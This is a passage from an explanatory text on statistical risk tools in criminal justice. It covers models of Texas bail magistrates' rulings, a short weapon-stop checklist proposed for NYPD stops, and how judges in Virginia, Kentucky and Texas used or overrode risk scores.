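Under this tree, a 22-year-old man with no hold and two earlier warrants has to pay bail, while a 40-year-old with the same record gets a personal bond unless he has lost an earlier one. The older man's warrants don't affect his result. A fast-and-frugal tree could not send the two men to different questions, because at least one answer to each of its questions must settle the decision. The tree's first line reflects a real pattern in which magistrates often granted personal bonds to people with immigration holds, apparently because they expected the immigration authorities to deal with them.

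The real trees matched at least 85% of the rulings for 17 of the 21 magistrates. Judge 4's tree matched 92%. Judge 2's matched only 77%, although it was so detailed that each of its final groups contained fewer than 20 cases.

Age was important in the models of all 21 magistrates, and the number of earlier warrants was important in 19. Whether the defendant was African American ranked among the top 15 facts for 12 magistrates. Race may be a proxy for something the records omit, so this doesn't prove that those magistrates decide by race. But a magistrate may not have noticed this pattern and would have good reason to examine it.

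### Rulings that no good tree could predict

These percentages leave out many of the hardest cases. Manchanda and colleagues had collected each magistrate's Rashomon set, meaning all the small trees that fit about equally well, and then removed every case that all of those trees got wrong. They removed about 18% of all cases, ranging from 2% to 33% for individual magistrates.

Researchers read the files for 100 of the removed cases and attributed each to one of three causes. Some were clerical errors. In one case, the data showed a personal bond, but the magistrate's comments argued against it, and someone had ticked several boxes on the form.

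In other cases, the magistrate knew about events outside the county that were missing from its records. One defendant explained that he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate granted a personal bond. This is a broken-leg case because the two-factor bail score would have given the man at least two points for the missed date, as if he had chosen to stay away.

The third cause was detail that came out at the hearing. Two defendants faced the same class of charge, misdemeanour assault on a family member. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle and received a personal bond with conditions. The other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child, and had to post a secured bond. The structured data did not record how serious each assault was.

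Manchanda and colleagues argue that courts will always need people who can step in when the data are wrong or the circumstances unusual. Their examples support this, though a wrongly ticked box isn't evidence that exceptions are needed, because the magistrate's actual decision may have been ordinary. Better records could resolve some of the other cases, for example if the county obtained files from its neighbours and staff coded how badly a victim was hurt. It is much harder to design a form that anticipates every good excuse for missing court.

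The finding that all 100 cases had an explanation is weaker than it looks, because the researchers knew how the magistrate had ruled, and anyone who searches a file for a reason will probably find one. Cases the trees predicted correctly may contain just as many unusual details. A fairer test would mix in some of those cases and have readers look for unusual details without knowing which cases the trees got wrong.

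An explanation also doesn't show that the magistrate was right to make an exception. The study did not examine whether defendants returned to court or committed new crimes, so it cannot provide the count of good and bad exceptions that Meehl asked for.

### How much the trees explain

Removing the cases that trees cannot predict will make the trees look better. Suppose a magistrate follows a fixed rule in 80% of cases and tosses a coin in the rest. Half the coin tosses will agree with the rule, so a tree that captures it will match 90% of the rulings. If researchers then remove the other 10%, the tree will match every remaining ruling, and the magistrate will appear to follow the rule in every case.

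For a magistrate with the average share of cases removed, matching 85% of the remainder means matching only about 70% of the original cases (0.85 × 0.82). Before the removal, the trees for at least 12 of the 21 magistrates matched less than 85% of cases. Judge 16's match rate rose from 83% to 92% after the removal. Part of this rise may come from a smaller penalty on complexity, which allowed larger trees the second time. Manchanda and colleagues also appear to have tested the trees on the same cases they used to build them, which would inflate the match rates further.

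A tree that always predicted a refusal would match 82.5% of the original rulings, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50% because it would miss every personal bond. On the remaining cases, Judge 4's tree had a balanced accuracy of 93% and Judge 2's had 75%. The trees therefore capture real patterns, but the claim that a simple rule covers at least 85% of most magistrates' decisions is too strong.

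### Similar defendants before different magistrates

To measure consistency, Manchanda and colleagues picked a case at random and matched it with two similar ones, one decided by the same magistrate and one by another. When matching cases, they gave the most weight to important facts such as age and type of offence. They repeated this process about 1,000 times for each pair of magistrates. Similar cases got the same ruling 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided both, and about 55% when different magistrates did.

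Manchanda and colleagues compare these figures with 50%, the agreement they would expect from random guessing. That benchmark is too low when one ruling is much more common than the other. Two magistrates who each refused personal bonds to 82.5% of defendants at random would agree 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175²). The 76% figure is only slightly above that, and the 55% figure is surprisingly far below it. The 55% may be so low because the average counts all magistrates equally, and those with few cases may grant personal bonds more often.

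The gap between the two figures is more informative. If all the magistrates followed the same rule, a defendant would be about as likely to get the same ruling in two cases decided by different magistrates as in two decided by the same one. Removing the unpredictable rulings probably raised the 76%, but with a common rule it would have raised the 55% as well. Some of the gap could come from differences between the magistrates' cases. A program that saw only the facts of a case could correctly guess the magistrate 12.7% of the time, compared with 4.8% by chance, and some magistrates saw more poor defendants or more people with immigration holds.

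The trees can also show where magistrates differ. Manchanda and colleagues applied two magistrates' trees to the same cases and searched for simple descriptions of the defendants they disagreed on. The trees for Judges 4 and 9 disagreed on 94% of defendants aged 24 or younger, compared with about 56% of all defendants. For Judges 4 and 7, the clearest disagreement was over young defendants with at most one earlier warrant who were accused of assaulting a family member, where the trees differed in 305 of 326 cases. The trees only predict what each magistrate would do, since no two magistrates ruled on the same hearing.

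### Showing magistrates their own rules

Manchanda and colleagues suggest using the trees for training and common guidelines, though they did not test whether magistrates who see their own tree decide differently. A court could start with the groups of defendants on which magistrates disagree most. If one magistrate usually releases young first-time defendants and another usually requires money bail, the court can tell without any data on outcomes that they cannot both be following the best rule for those defendants.

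Working out which magistrate is closer to the best rule requires data on outcomes. Some judges make systematic mistakes, as Rambachan found in New York, and a tree fitted to one of those judges would consistently recommend the same mistakes. Telling magistrates to follow their own trees more closely would make each of them more predictable, but it wouldn't reduce the differences between them.

A court without outcome data could instead combine its magistrates' judgements. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist and 0.31 for the typical model. A model of the average did nearly as well, at 0.33. Having every magistrate judge every case would be far too slow, but a court could have them all rule on the same few hundred written cases and build one tree from the majority decisions.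 This would cancel out individual quirks but not mistakes that most of the magistrates share, such as the English magistrates' habit of following the police and the prosecution.

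## A short checklist for police stops in New York

A police officer who stops someone on the street makes the decision and also supplies the facts behind it, usually recording those facts afterwards, whereas a magistrate mostly rules on facts that other people have written down.

Under *Terry v. Ohio*, a 1968 Supreme Court decision, American police officers may briefly stop a person on "reasonable suspicion" of a crime. They may also pat down the person's outer clothing (a frisk) if they suspect that the person is armed and dangerous. Officers must be able to state specific facts that support their suspicion, so a hunch is not enough, but they need less evidence than for an arrest. New York's police department (NYPD) recorded 2.9 million stops between 2008 and 2012 and let nearly 90% of the people go without further action. More than 80% of those stopped were black or Hispanic, in a city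 where these groups make up about half the population. In 2013 a federal judge ruled in *Floyd v. City of New York* that the practice was unconstitutional.

*Precinct or Prejudice?* (Goel, Rao and Shroff, 2016) analysed the 760,502 stops in which officers suspected illegal possession of a weapon. Success is easy to define for these stops, because the officer either finds a weapon or does not.

### Estimating the chance of a weapon

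After a stop, the officer filled in a form with the time, the place, the person's appearance and the reasons for the stop, ticking the reasons on a list that included "suspicious bulge", "furtive movements" and "high crime area". Goel and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to about 300,000 stops from 2009 and 2010, using only facts that an officer could have known before the stop. They then used the model to estimate the chance of finding a weapon in each of 288,158 stops from the next two years.

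The regression also used the share of nearby stops in which officers had found a weapon the year before. It weighted each of those stops by exp(−*d*²/2), where *d* is the distance in kilometres, so a stop one kilometre away counted 61% as much as one at the same spot, and a stop three kilometres away counted 1% as much. The regression had 7,705 variables because it included every pair of facts as well as each fact alone. Its AUC on the later stops was 0.83. Its probabilities were also accurate. It estimated a 5% chance of a weapon in 7,310 stops, and officers found one in 367 (5%) of them.

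Officers found a weapon in only 3% of the later stops. The estimated chance of finding one was below 1% in 43% of these stops, and below 0.5% in 19%. Most of the weapons were knives, and in 95% of the stops the chance of finding a gun was less than 1%.

If officers had made only the 6% of stops with the highest estimated chance of finding a weapon, they would still have found just over half of the weapons. Finding 90% would have taken 58% of the stops.

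### Three signs and a local threshold

No officer can work through 7,705 variables on the street, so Goel and colleagues fitted a smaller regression that used only 18 reasons from the form, the city's 77 police precincts and three types of place (public housing, public transport and everywhere else). They did not let any reason lower the estimate. Thirteen of the 18, including furtive movements, then got a weight of zero, and rounding removed two more.

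| Reason for the stop | Points | Regression weight |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious object | 3 | 2.6 |
| Sights and sounds of criminal activity | 1 | 0.8 |
| Suspicious bulge | 1 | 0.6 |
| Witness report | 0 | 0.1 |
| Ongoing investigation | 0 | 0.1 |

A weight of 2.6 multiplies the odds of finding a weapon by about 13, and a weight of 0.6 by less than two.

The officer adds up the points and makes the stop only if the total reaches the local threshold, which is

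local threshold = *T* − precinct weight − place weight

The city chooses *T*, and a higher *T* means fewer stops everywhere. The weights come from the regression and are low where past stops rarely found weapons. To use invented numbers, if *T* is 1 and an area's two weights add up to −2, the local threshold is 3. If the weights add up to 1, the threshold is 0, and officers there make stops as they did before.

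Goel, Perelman and colleagues (2017), in *Combatting Police Discrimination in the Age of Big Data*, describe thresholds from 1 to 5 points. A threshold of 1 requires any one of the three signs, 3 requires a suspicious object, and 5 requires all three.

Two of the stops in the *Floyd* case show how the score works, assuming a local threshold of 1:

- Police stopped Devin Almonor, a thin 13-year-old, in Harlem one Saturday evening in March 2010. The recorded reasons were that he fitted a description and moved furtively. He scores 0, so the officer should not stop him.
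- Police stopped Cornelio McDonald at about one in the morning in December 2009, because of a suspicious bulge and an ongoing investigation. He scores 1 + 0 = 1, so the officer may stop him.

The full regression estimated the chance of a weapon at 3% for Almonor and 4% for McDonald. The judge found Almonor's stop unreasonable. She also found McDonald's stop discriminatory, because the police had chosen him over people who were not black and were behaving the same way. The score cannot reveal that kind of discrimination because it is calculated for one suspect at a time.

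With the short score, officers would need to make 8% of the stops to find half of the weapons, compared with 6% using the full regression. A version with one threshold for the whole city, instead of local thresholds, did considerably worse. Angelino and colleagues also found that suspicious objects and location mattered when they ran CORELS, the program for building rule lists, on New York data about people whom officers frisked or searched. With the heavier penalty on length, every list predicted a weapon if the reason for the stop was a suspicious object or the stop took place on public transport.

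### The effect on racial disparities

When officers stopped people on suspicion of having a weapon, they found one on 11% of white people, but on only 3.6% of Hispanic people and 2.5% of black people. This is partly because officers acted on weaker evidence in high-crime areas, especially in public housing, where they mostly stopped black and Hispanic people. To allow for this, Goel and colleagues re-estimated each black suspect's chance of having a weapon as if the suspect were white and everything else on the form were the same. The average rose from 2.5% to 3.8%, which suggests that officers needed less evidence to stop a black person.

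That comparison has a weakness, which Abrams and Goonetilleke (2025) discuss in *Stop and Frisk Around the Country*. Averages can differ even when officers apply the same standard to everyone. Suppose they stop anyone with at least a 2% chance of having a weapon. If half of the white suspects have a 2% chance and half have 10%, the average is 6%. If the black suspects are split evenly between 2% and 4%, the average is 3%. Researchers are still working on better tests. *The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (2026) applies a new one to New York's stops from 2008 to 2012, comparing stops made in daylight with those made in darkness, when bias should have less effect.

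Making fewer stops would reduce the burden on black New Yorkers, whatever the cause of the disparity. They made up 61% of the people stopped on suspicion of having a weapon, but 49% of those in the highest-scoring tenth of stops. If police made only that tenth, then for every 1,000 stops they make now, the number of black people stopped would fall from 610 to 49, and the number of others from 390 to 51. Most of the benefit would come from making fewer stops, and only a little from the change in who is stopped.

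### Officers supply the facts

A bail score uses age and missed court dates from official records, but the stop score depends on what an officer says he saw, which can easily change. In Almonor's case, the form completed just after the stop did not mention a bulge. A computerised version from the next day did, although the officer later testified that he had not seen one. That extra tick would raise Almonor's score from 0 to 1 and make the stop acceptable under the rule.

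Late entries could also distort the points. Suppose officers notice a suspicious object in 50 stops and find a weapon in five of them. If they find weapons in ten other stops and tick "suspicious object" afterwards, the records will show 15 weapons in 60 such stops, a rate of 25% instead of 10%.

Goel and colleagues (2017) acknowledge this risk but report no sign of widespread manipulation. Officers found nothing in most weapon stops, for example, so they were clearly not choosing that category only after finding a weapon. This is reassuring about the old data, but nobody was using a score then. If a stop needed three points, officers would have a new reason to report a suspicious object.

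Officers already use stock phrases. Lane (2026) reports in *NYPD's specialized units conduct unconstitutional stops at higher rate, court monitor finds* that the monitor the court appointed after *Floyd* found "rectangular bulge" and "L-shaped object" recurring in stop reports. Different officers on the same team had written similar accounts of different encounters. Under the score, those phrases would presumably be worth one and three points, respectively.

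An officer can also avoid the rule by not reporting the stop. The monitor, Denerstein (2026), found no report for 31% of the stops audited in early 2025 (*Twenty-Eighth Report of the Independent Monitor*). By the last quarter of that year, the figure was 18% (NYPD Monitor, *Monitor's 32nd Report*, 2026). Neither figure includes stops for which officers left their body cameras off. If officers mostly leave out stops in which they found nothing, the remaining records will make their suspicions look better founded than they were.

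In early 2025, cameras recorded 96% of the reported stops in full, so a reviewer can often check the video for the bulge that the officer described. But a bulge that was visible from two metres away at night may not show up on the recording.

### Whether a score can show individual suspicion

The law requires suspicion of a particular person, and the Supreme Court has refused to quantify it. Goel and colleagues argue that a number would still help judges. The regression uses facts that the NYPD chose for the form, and the department can add any that are missing. An officer who claims to have known more must be able to say what it was.

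This requirement limits overrides, because an officer cannot rely on a feeling he cannot explain. Broken-leg cases still occur, though. If a woman points at a man and says he has just shown her a gun, the form would count this as a witness report, which is worth no points. An officer would be right to override the score and could easily state the reason.

Lawyers can also go wrong when they classify the reasons for a stop. In *Floyd*, experts classified the possible justifications by hand and judged only about 5% of all stops unjustified. They rejected "furtive movements" on its own but accepted it together with "high crime area". Yet stops were 18% more likely to lead to an arrest when officers had not ticked "furtive movements", and 22% more likely when they had not ticked "high crime area". A statistical check would have shown that neither reason deserved much weight.

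Nobody has settled how high the chance of finding a weapon should be to justify a stop. The Supreme Court has approved roadblocks that caught drunk drivers in 1.6% of cars, but a roadblock stops everyone briefly and is less intrusive than a frisk. In a dissent, Justice Scalia suggested that suspicion of drunk driving needs a chance of at least one in 20. If the 3% chance in Almonor's case was too low, so was the chance in about 80% of New York's weapon stops in 2011 and 2012. But the judge in *Floyd* did not decide Almonor's case by probability, so it is a weak basis for a general threshold.

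The legal scholar Orin Kerr has warned that judges who are given a number may stop asking what the police left out. Goel and colleagues doubt that judges reviewing stops ask this much now, but Kerr's concern still seems serious when the police supply every input. It would be safer to use the score only to rule out weak stops and still require officers to justify the rest. Otherwise, officers could rely on a person's location instead of grounds for suspicion. For example, the CORELS list predicts a weapon on anyone officers search on public transport, and no court should accept that as a reason to search a particular passenger.

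### People never stopped, and deterrence

Goel and colleagues designed the rule for people whom an officer already wants to stop. It is easier to test than a bail score because it only filters stops that officers actually made. The result of every stop it would keep is already on record, so researchers don't have to estimate unseen outcomes.

But the data cover only people whom officers stopped. A bulge may be a good sign of a weapon among people who already look suspicious to an officer, but less reliable in the general population, where it could be a large phone. Adjusting a model for fairness does not solve this problem. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) used the New York stops to show that models adjusted to treat racial groups equally among people stopped can still disadvantage the same groups in the city's whole population.

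The calculation also assumes that people's behaviour would stay the same. If fewer stops led more people to carry weapons, the rule would do worse in practice than on old records. Goel and colleagues reply that deterrence cannot legally justify stopping someone without suspicion. That answers the legal objection, but city officials would still want to know whether violence would rise.

The evidence that stops prevent crime is weak. Chohlas-Wood, Gerchick and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Measuring Excessive and Discriminatory Policing*, concluded that stops in New York and Nashville had not achieved their stated safety goals. Abrams and Goonetilleke also found little good evidence that the tactic works. In their data from large American cities, officers made far fewer frisks in 2023 than in 2019, and the share that found a gun rose in almost every city, though it never exceeded 10%.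 Officers may therefore be able to drop many of the least promising frisks without using a score.

In the last four months of 2013, after the *Floyd* ruling, New York officers made 3,985 stops for suspected weapons, down from 33,683 a year earlier. The share of stops that turned up a weapon rose from 3% to 11%, so officers found roughly 57% fewer weapons while making 88% fewer stops. Goel and colleagues estimate that if officers had made the same number of stops but chosen them using the full regression, 17% would have turned up a weapon.

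### Guiding officers and auditing them

*Personalized Risk Assessments in the Criminal Justice System* (Goel, Rao and Shroff, 2016) proposes using these methods to guide officers before a stop and to audit stops afterwards. Guidance can spare an innocent person the stop, but it has to be simple enough to use in seconds. An audit can use the full regression and compare thousands of stops, although it comes too late for the people already stopped. It might show, for example, that stops for furtive movements in one neighbourhood rarely find weapons, so commanders could tell officers there to make fewer of them.

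Auditing seems the better place to start, because a mistaken estimate for one stop does less harm when a person reviews the file before anyone acts on it. Auditors can also watch for manipulation. If officers report more suspicious objects but find weapons in a smaller share of those stops, they may be ticking the box to satisfy the rule. The short score would still help explain to an officer why a stop looked weak, which is hard to do with 7,705 variables.

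No police force appears to have adopted the stop score for either purpose. Its developers did not press for immediate adoption but suggested that such rules might begin as presumptions for some kinds of stop. The NYPD has removed "furtive movements" from the justifications on its stop report form. Its auditors check a sample of stop reports from every command to see whether the stops had a sufficient legal basis (NYPD Monitor, *26th Monitor Report*, 2025). Their findings generally agree with the monitor's, but officers' immediate supervisors approve nearly all stops, including unlawful ones.

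A score could help auditors choose which reports to read first, but only if the department audits the units that need it most. In the monitor's sample of 603 stops by specialised units in 2025, 17% were unlawful, compared with 6% of stops by other officers. ProPublica's *Despite Court Order, NYPD Failed to Properly Monitor Stop-and-Frisks by Aggressive Unit* reports that more than 2,000 stops by one of these units, the Community Response Team, never received the court-ordered review.

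## How judges used risk scores in Virginia, Kentucky and Texas

The gains claimed for the stop score and the two-factor bail score were calculated from old records. Judges across Virginia, however, have received a point score since 2002 and are free to ignore it.

### Virginia's worksheet

In the mid-1990s Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free prison beds, it aimed to give 25% of nonviolent offenders a punishment other than prison (Virginia Code, 2014). A new state body, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, had to find the safest 25%. Its staff analysed 1,500 nonviolent offenders and built a score that predicts a new felony conviction within three years.

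The score applies to people convicted of drug, theft or fraud felonies for whom the state's sentencing guidelines already recommend jail or prison. It excludes anyone with a violent felony on record. A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the worksheet. Slides by the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission list the facts that counted in the version used until 2013:

- type of offence, and any additional offences
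- age and sex
- no regular job
- never married by the age of 26
- an arrest in the past 18 months
- earlier felony convictions, and earlier terms in jail or prison

According to *Sentencing by the Numbers*, jobless single men in their 20s start with 36 points, which puts them close to the cut-off before anyone considers the crime. Being under 30 accounts for 13 of those points, and being male, jobless and never married accounts for the other 23. A man in this group who has been in jail or prison five times gets nine more points for those terms, fewer than he gets for his age. That brings his total to at least 45, well over the cut-off.

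The Commission set the cut-off so that about a quarter of offenders scored below it, and raised it by three points in 2004. For anyone below the cut-off, a ticked box on the worksheet's cover recommends "alternative punishment", or diversion. Diversion means probation or something similar if the guidelines recommend jail, and can also mean a shorter term in jail if they recommend prison, which in Virginia means more than 12 months. The score itself appears later in the worksheet, with no estimate of the chance of reoffending.

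Judges must normally explain in writing why they sentenced outside the guidelines. If the box recommending diversion is ticked, both diversion and the original jail or prison term count as following the guidelines, so a judge can reject the recommendation without giving a reason. A judge who diverts an offender without that recommendation must explain why in writing.

### Just above and just below the cut-off

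Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in the working paper *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, tested whether judges paid attention to the box by comparing sentences on either side of the cut-off. People one point below the cut-off are much like people one point above it, but only those below it have the box ticked. If judges ignored the worksheet, sentences would not jump at the cut-off.

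In the first two years, people just above the cut-off were six percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than people just below it, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published version puts the difference in sentence length at about 1.75 months, on an average sentence of nearly 11 months. The comparison would be invalid if prosecutors adjusted the points to push people over the cut-off, but Stevenson and Doleac found no cluster of scores on either side, and the people on both sides were similar in age, race and criminal record.

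However, the cut-off also changes when judges must give written reasons. Some judges may have jailed people just above it to avoid the extra paperwork of diverting them, so the jump may overstate how much judges trusted the score.

Overall, judges diverted 44% of the people recommended for diversion based on their scores, and 16% of the others. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) show in a policy brief that the rate for people below the cut-off ranged from about 20% for the strictest judge to almost 70% for the most lenient.

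### Before and after the score

Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences from the two years before the score was introduced with those from the two years after, to find out whether it changed the total amount of imprisonment or crime. Courts could have become harsher in that time for other reasons, so Stevenson and Doleac used offenders who were not eligible for the score as a control group. For example, if the share going to jail or prison rose from 80% to 83% among eligible offenders and from 70% to 73% among the others, they would not attribute the three-point rise to the score, because it happened in both groups.

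Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable change in how many eligible offenders went to jail or prison. Their working paper reported a small but statistically significant rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years. In the appendix to the published version, the estimated rise is 0.8 points, on a base of 19%, with a margin of error of about one point either way. That estimate is too uncertain to show that the score increased crime, but it makes a substantial fall in crime very unlikely. The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), concludes only that there was no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

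In one slightly more favourable result from the working paper, new felony charges, as opposed to convictions, fell by about 1.4 points over five to seven years. The drop was only borderline significant, and sentences in that sample had also become slightly longer, which would prevent some crime regardless of how well judges chose whom to lock up.

Virginia had meant the score only to make sentences lighter, but judges also seem to have treated an empty box as a reason to be stricter. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the highest fifth. A separate score for sex offenders could only raise the top of the recommended range, yet sentences for rape became about 24% shorter on average after it was introduced. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score protected them from public anger if they were lenient.

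Moving prison time from low scorers to high scorers should reduce crime, but the amount moved was small. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that a year behind bars prevents a new felony charge that year for about 27% of the highest-scoring third of offenders and 14% of the lowest-scoring third. Moving one month from a low scorer to a high scorer would therefore prevent about one charge for every 100 swaps. A 10% change in an 11-month sentence is about a month, and it affected only a fifth of offenders at each end, so the overall rate of new felony charges would fall by roughly 0.2 percentage points, which is too little for the study to have detected.

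The score is also a weak predictor, with an AUC of 0.579, where guessing would give 0.5. A random forest that used many more facts, including race and exact age, reached only 0.591, so the score's simplicity doesn't explain its weakness. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that the people scored are too alike to rank well, since the worksheet leaves out violent offenders and people who would get probation anyway.

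Prison seems to have made high scorers less likely to reoffend after release, so later offences probably did not cancel out the benefit of locking them up. People just above the cut-off, who served more time, were eight percentage points less likely than people just below it to face a new felony charge within three years, and six points less likely within seven.

### Lenience towards young defendants

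Stevenson and Doleac attribute the disappointing results mainly to judges' unwillingness to treat youth as a reason for prison. Young people reoffend more, so almost every risk score gives them extra points. But courts have long been more lenient with them because they are impulsive, easily led and less to blame. Among people with the same score and recommended sentence, judges were six to seven percentage points more likely to divert those under 23.

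The appendix shows the same pattern in sentence lengths. Among defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge, sentences were about 23% shorter for people under 23, about 12% shorter for women and about 7% shorter for unemployed people. Accounting for the random forest's prediction barely changed these differences, so the judges do not seem to have been responding to risks that the simpler score missed.

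This kind of override differs from a broken-leg case because the judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think he deserves less punishment. Many American laws reflect the same view. Every state has a separate justice system for children, and some have special provisions for adult offenders up to 21 or 25. If judges are lenient for this reason, their lenience is not a mistake, and the simulated gains from bail rules may be too high because the simulations count lenience to risky young defendants as an error.

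The sentences alone cannot prove this, because a judge who underestimates how often 19-year-olds reoffend would make the same decisions. Evidence supports both explanations. The score counts being male and being jobless as risks, but judges discounted only joblessness, so their lenience towards women and the unemployed looks more like mercy than bad forecasting. But Rambachan and Ludwig compared New York defendants only within broad age groups and still found judges who made systematic mistakes, so sympathy for the young cannot be the whole explanation.

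A second aim does not excuse every override. Black defendants got sentences about 12% longer than others with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. The judges may have known something about these cases that is missing from the data, but no judge could openly defend race itself as a reason. Youth is a reason they could defend, and if Virginia wants to be lenient to young offenders, it could write that into the rule. For example, it could keep the age points, which make the forecast more accurate, but set a higher cut-off for people under 23. Judges could then reach the result most of them seem to want without overriding the score.

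### If judges had always followed the score

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if every judge had complied. This is harder to define than it sounds, because the worksheet recommends diversion without specifying a sentence, and it recommends nothing new for people above the cut-off. The appendix tries four versions, each compared with sentencing before the score:

| Sentence below the cut-off | Sentence above the cut-off | Share sent to jail or prison | Average sentence length |
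|---|---|---|---|
| No incarceration | What the judge actually gave | −19 points | about −40% |
| None if the guidelines recommend jail, 12 months in jail if they recommend prison | What the judge actually gave | −7 points | about −12% |
| None if the guidelines recommend jail, 12 months in jail if they recommend prison | Average for that score and guideline sentence | +5 points | about −20% |
| No incarceration | Average for that score and guideline sentence | −7 points | about −51% |

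The third version sends more people to jail because everyone above the cut-off gets the average sentence, including the 16% whom judges actually diverted. The published conclusion that strict compliance would reduce incarceration therefore holds for sentence length in all four versions, but for the number of people jailed in only three.

Young defendants would have borne much of this burden. In the working paper's simulation, the chance of jail or prison for people under 23 rises by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences become about 45% longer (the paper's introduction gives 53%). With judges free to override the scores, the actual increases were four percentage points and about 12%.

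The effect by race is smaller and less certain. Full compliance would have raised black defendants' chance of incarceration by 3.7 percentage points relative to white defendants, but the gap shrinks and is no longer statistically significant if defendants diverted from prison are assumed to spend six or twelve months in jail instead of being released. White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to score below the cut-off than black defendants with the same guideline sentence. However, judges already sentenced black defendants more harshly, so following the score would have changed less for them than for young people, whom judges had treated leniently.

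The actual policy also had no detectable effect on the racial gap statewide. But in the courts that seemed to respond most to the score, black defendants' sentences grew by about 17% relative to white defendants'. One reason is that judges there, as elsewhere, were more lenient with high-scoring defendants who were white.

Because of selective labels, the simulation does not estimate crime. So it can show who would have gained and lost if judges had followed the risk scores, but not whether Virginia would have been safer.

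### A default in Kentucky

Kentucky gave its score more authority than Virginia did. Its bail checklist consisted of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant had missed court dates, had a pending case or had a confirmed local address. A score of 0–5 meant low risk, 6–13 moderate risk and 14–24 high risk. A court officer telephoned the judge with the risk level within a day of the arrest, and the judge decided in a few minutes. From June 2011, state law made release without money bail the default for everyone at low or moderate risk. The judge could override the default just by giving the officer a reason, even one as short as "flight risk".

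*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2024) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a forecast. Judges could already get risk levels before the law, so for most of them only the recommendation was new. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants, who had no default recommendation.

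Comparing defendants on either side of the cut-off gives a smaller but still substantial effect. After the law, defendants with 13 points were 13.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those with 14. Some of that gap came from the word "high" and from differences in criminal record, but these existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.1 percentage points. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves an effect of 7.6 percentage points for the recommendation. Albright lowers this to 6.2, assuming that some judges had not asked for the risk level until the law made them consider it.

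The default repeated information judges already had from the score, yet it changed their decisions, which suggests that the score did more than inform them. Albright argues that the default protected judges from blame, because they could say they had followed the legislature's recommendation if someone they released committed a crime. White defendants benefited more than black defendants with the same score, mainly because judges in areas with more black defendants followed the default less often.

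The law had a much smaller effect on who was in jail. According to Stevenson and Doleac's policy brief, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got out before trial rose 4 points, from 63% to 67%, whereas full compliance would have raised it 37 points. Many of the people judges now released without money bail would presumably have paid bail and got out anyway. Within a couple of years, the release rate was lower than before the law.

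The median judge in Kentucky overrode the default about two-thirds of the time. About 90% of defendants qualified for release without money bail under the default, but judges had been granting it to only 32%. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched the judges' existing practice. Judges could therefore trust the checklist to identify who was riskier and still override the default often, because they disagreed with the legislature about how much risk to accept.

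### Why the effects fade

In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) compared defendants in a large Texas county from just before and just after it introduced a bail score overnight. Release without money bail rose by 6.5% and detention before trial fell by 8.5%. Both figures are relative to the earlier rates, so a detention rate of 40% would fall to about 37%. Neither effect lasted beyond two months. Violent crime by people awaiting trial did not increase, but there were some signs that nonviolent crime did.

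The effect faded more slowly in Virginia. The jump in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, and in most later years it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low scorers whom judges diverted fell gradually from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017.

Training and novelty probably explain some of the early enthusiasm. Judges may also have tried the score and decided it was of little use, which would be reasonable given its AUC of 0.58. In a survey of Virginia judges, only half said they always or almost always considered it, and one remarked, "I also don't go to psychics". Judges also rarely hear about people who stay out of trouble, but may read in the newspaper about someone who reoffends.

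That imbalance gives judges a lasting reason to be strict. Kentucky's judges have to win elections, and Virginia's need the legislature to reappoint them every eight years. A score may also protect judges less after the first notorious crime by someone rated low-risk. Stevenson and Doleac contrast both states with New Jersey, where the governor appoints the judges and the jail population fell sharply after a bail reform that included a risk score. The reform made other changes too, so the fall can't be attributed to the score alone.

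Virginia's decline may since have reversed. In 2013 the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission replaced the worksheet with two new ones, for drug offences and for theft and fraud, and dropped the questions about jobs and marriage. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2025) shows that the new worksheets recommended diversion for 49% of the 4,225 people assessed that year, and that judges diverted 49.3% of those. The worksheets now recommend diversion for a much larger share of offenders than the original 25%, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

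### What written reasons would change

The same report puts judges' agreement with the guidelines in these cases at 88%. The figure is that high even though judges refused half of the recommended diversions, because a refusal also counts as agreement. An official who saw only the 88% would conclude that the policy was working well.

Requiring a reason for each refusal would correct the statistics and might also change some decisions. Virginia's judges stay within the guidelines in about 80% of all felony cases, where departures need a written explanation, but followed only 44% of the diversion recommendations, which they could refuse without giving a reason. This difference is weak evidence that requiring explanations makes judges comply more, because the Commission based the guidelines for nonviolent offenders largely on past sentences, so they mostly match what judges already tend to do.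 Kentucky required a spoken reason, and the median judge still overrode most recommendations.

Kentucky required little explanation, though. An answer like "flight risk" names what the checklist had already estimated, so it doesn't show what the judge knew that the checklist missed. A more useful form would ask the judge to name either a fact that the score leaves out or an aim other than preventing crime. A judge could write "he has a ticket to Mexico" for the first or "he is 19" for the second. The state could check the facts against outcomes and debate the aims openly.

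Selective labels make that check hard unless the override released someone, and most overrides in Virginia and Kentucky went the other way.

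## A randomised trial of a bail score in Dane County, Wisconsin

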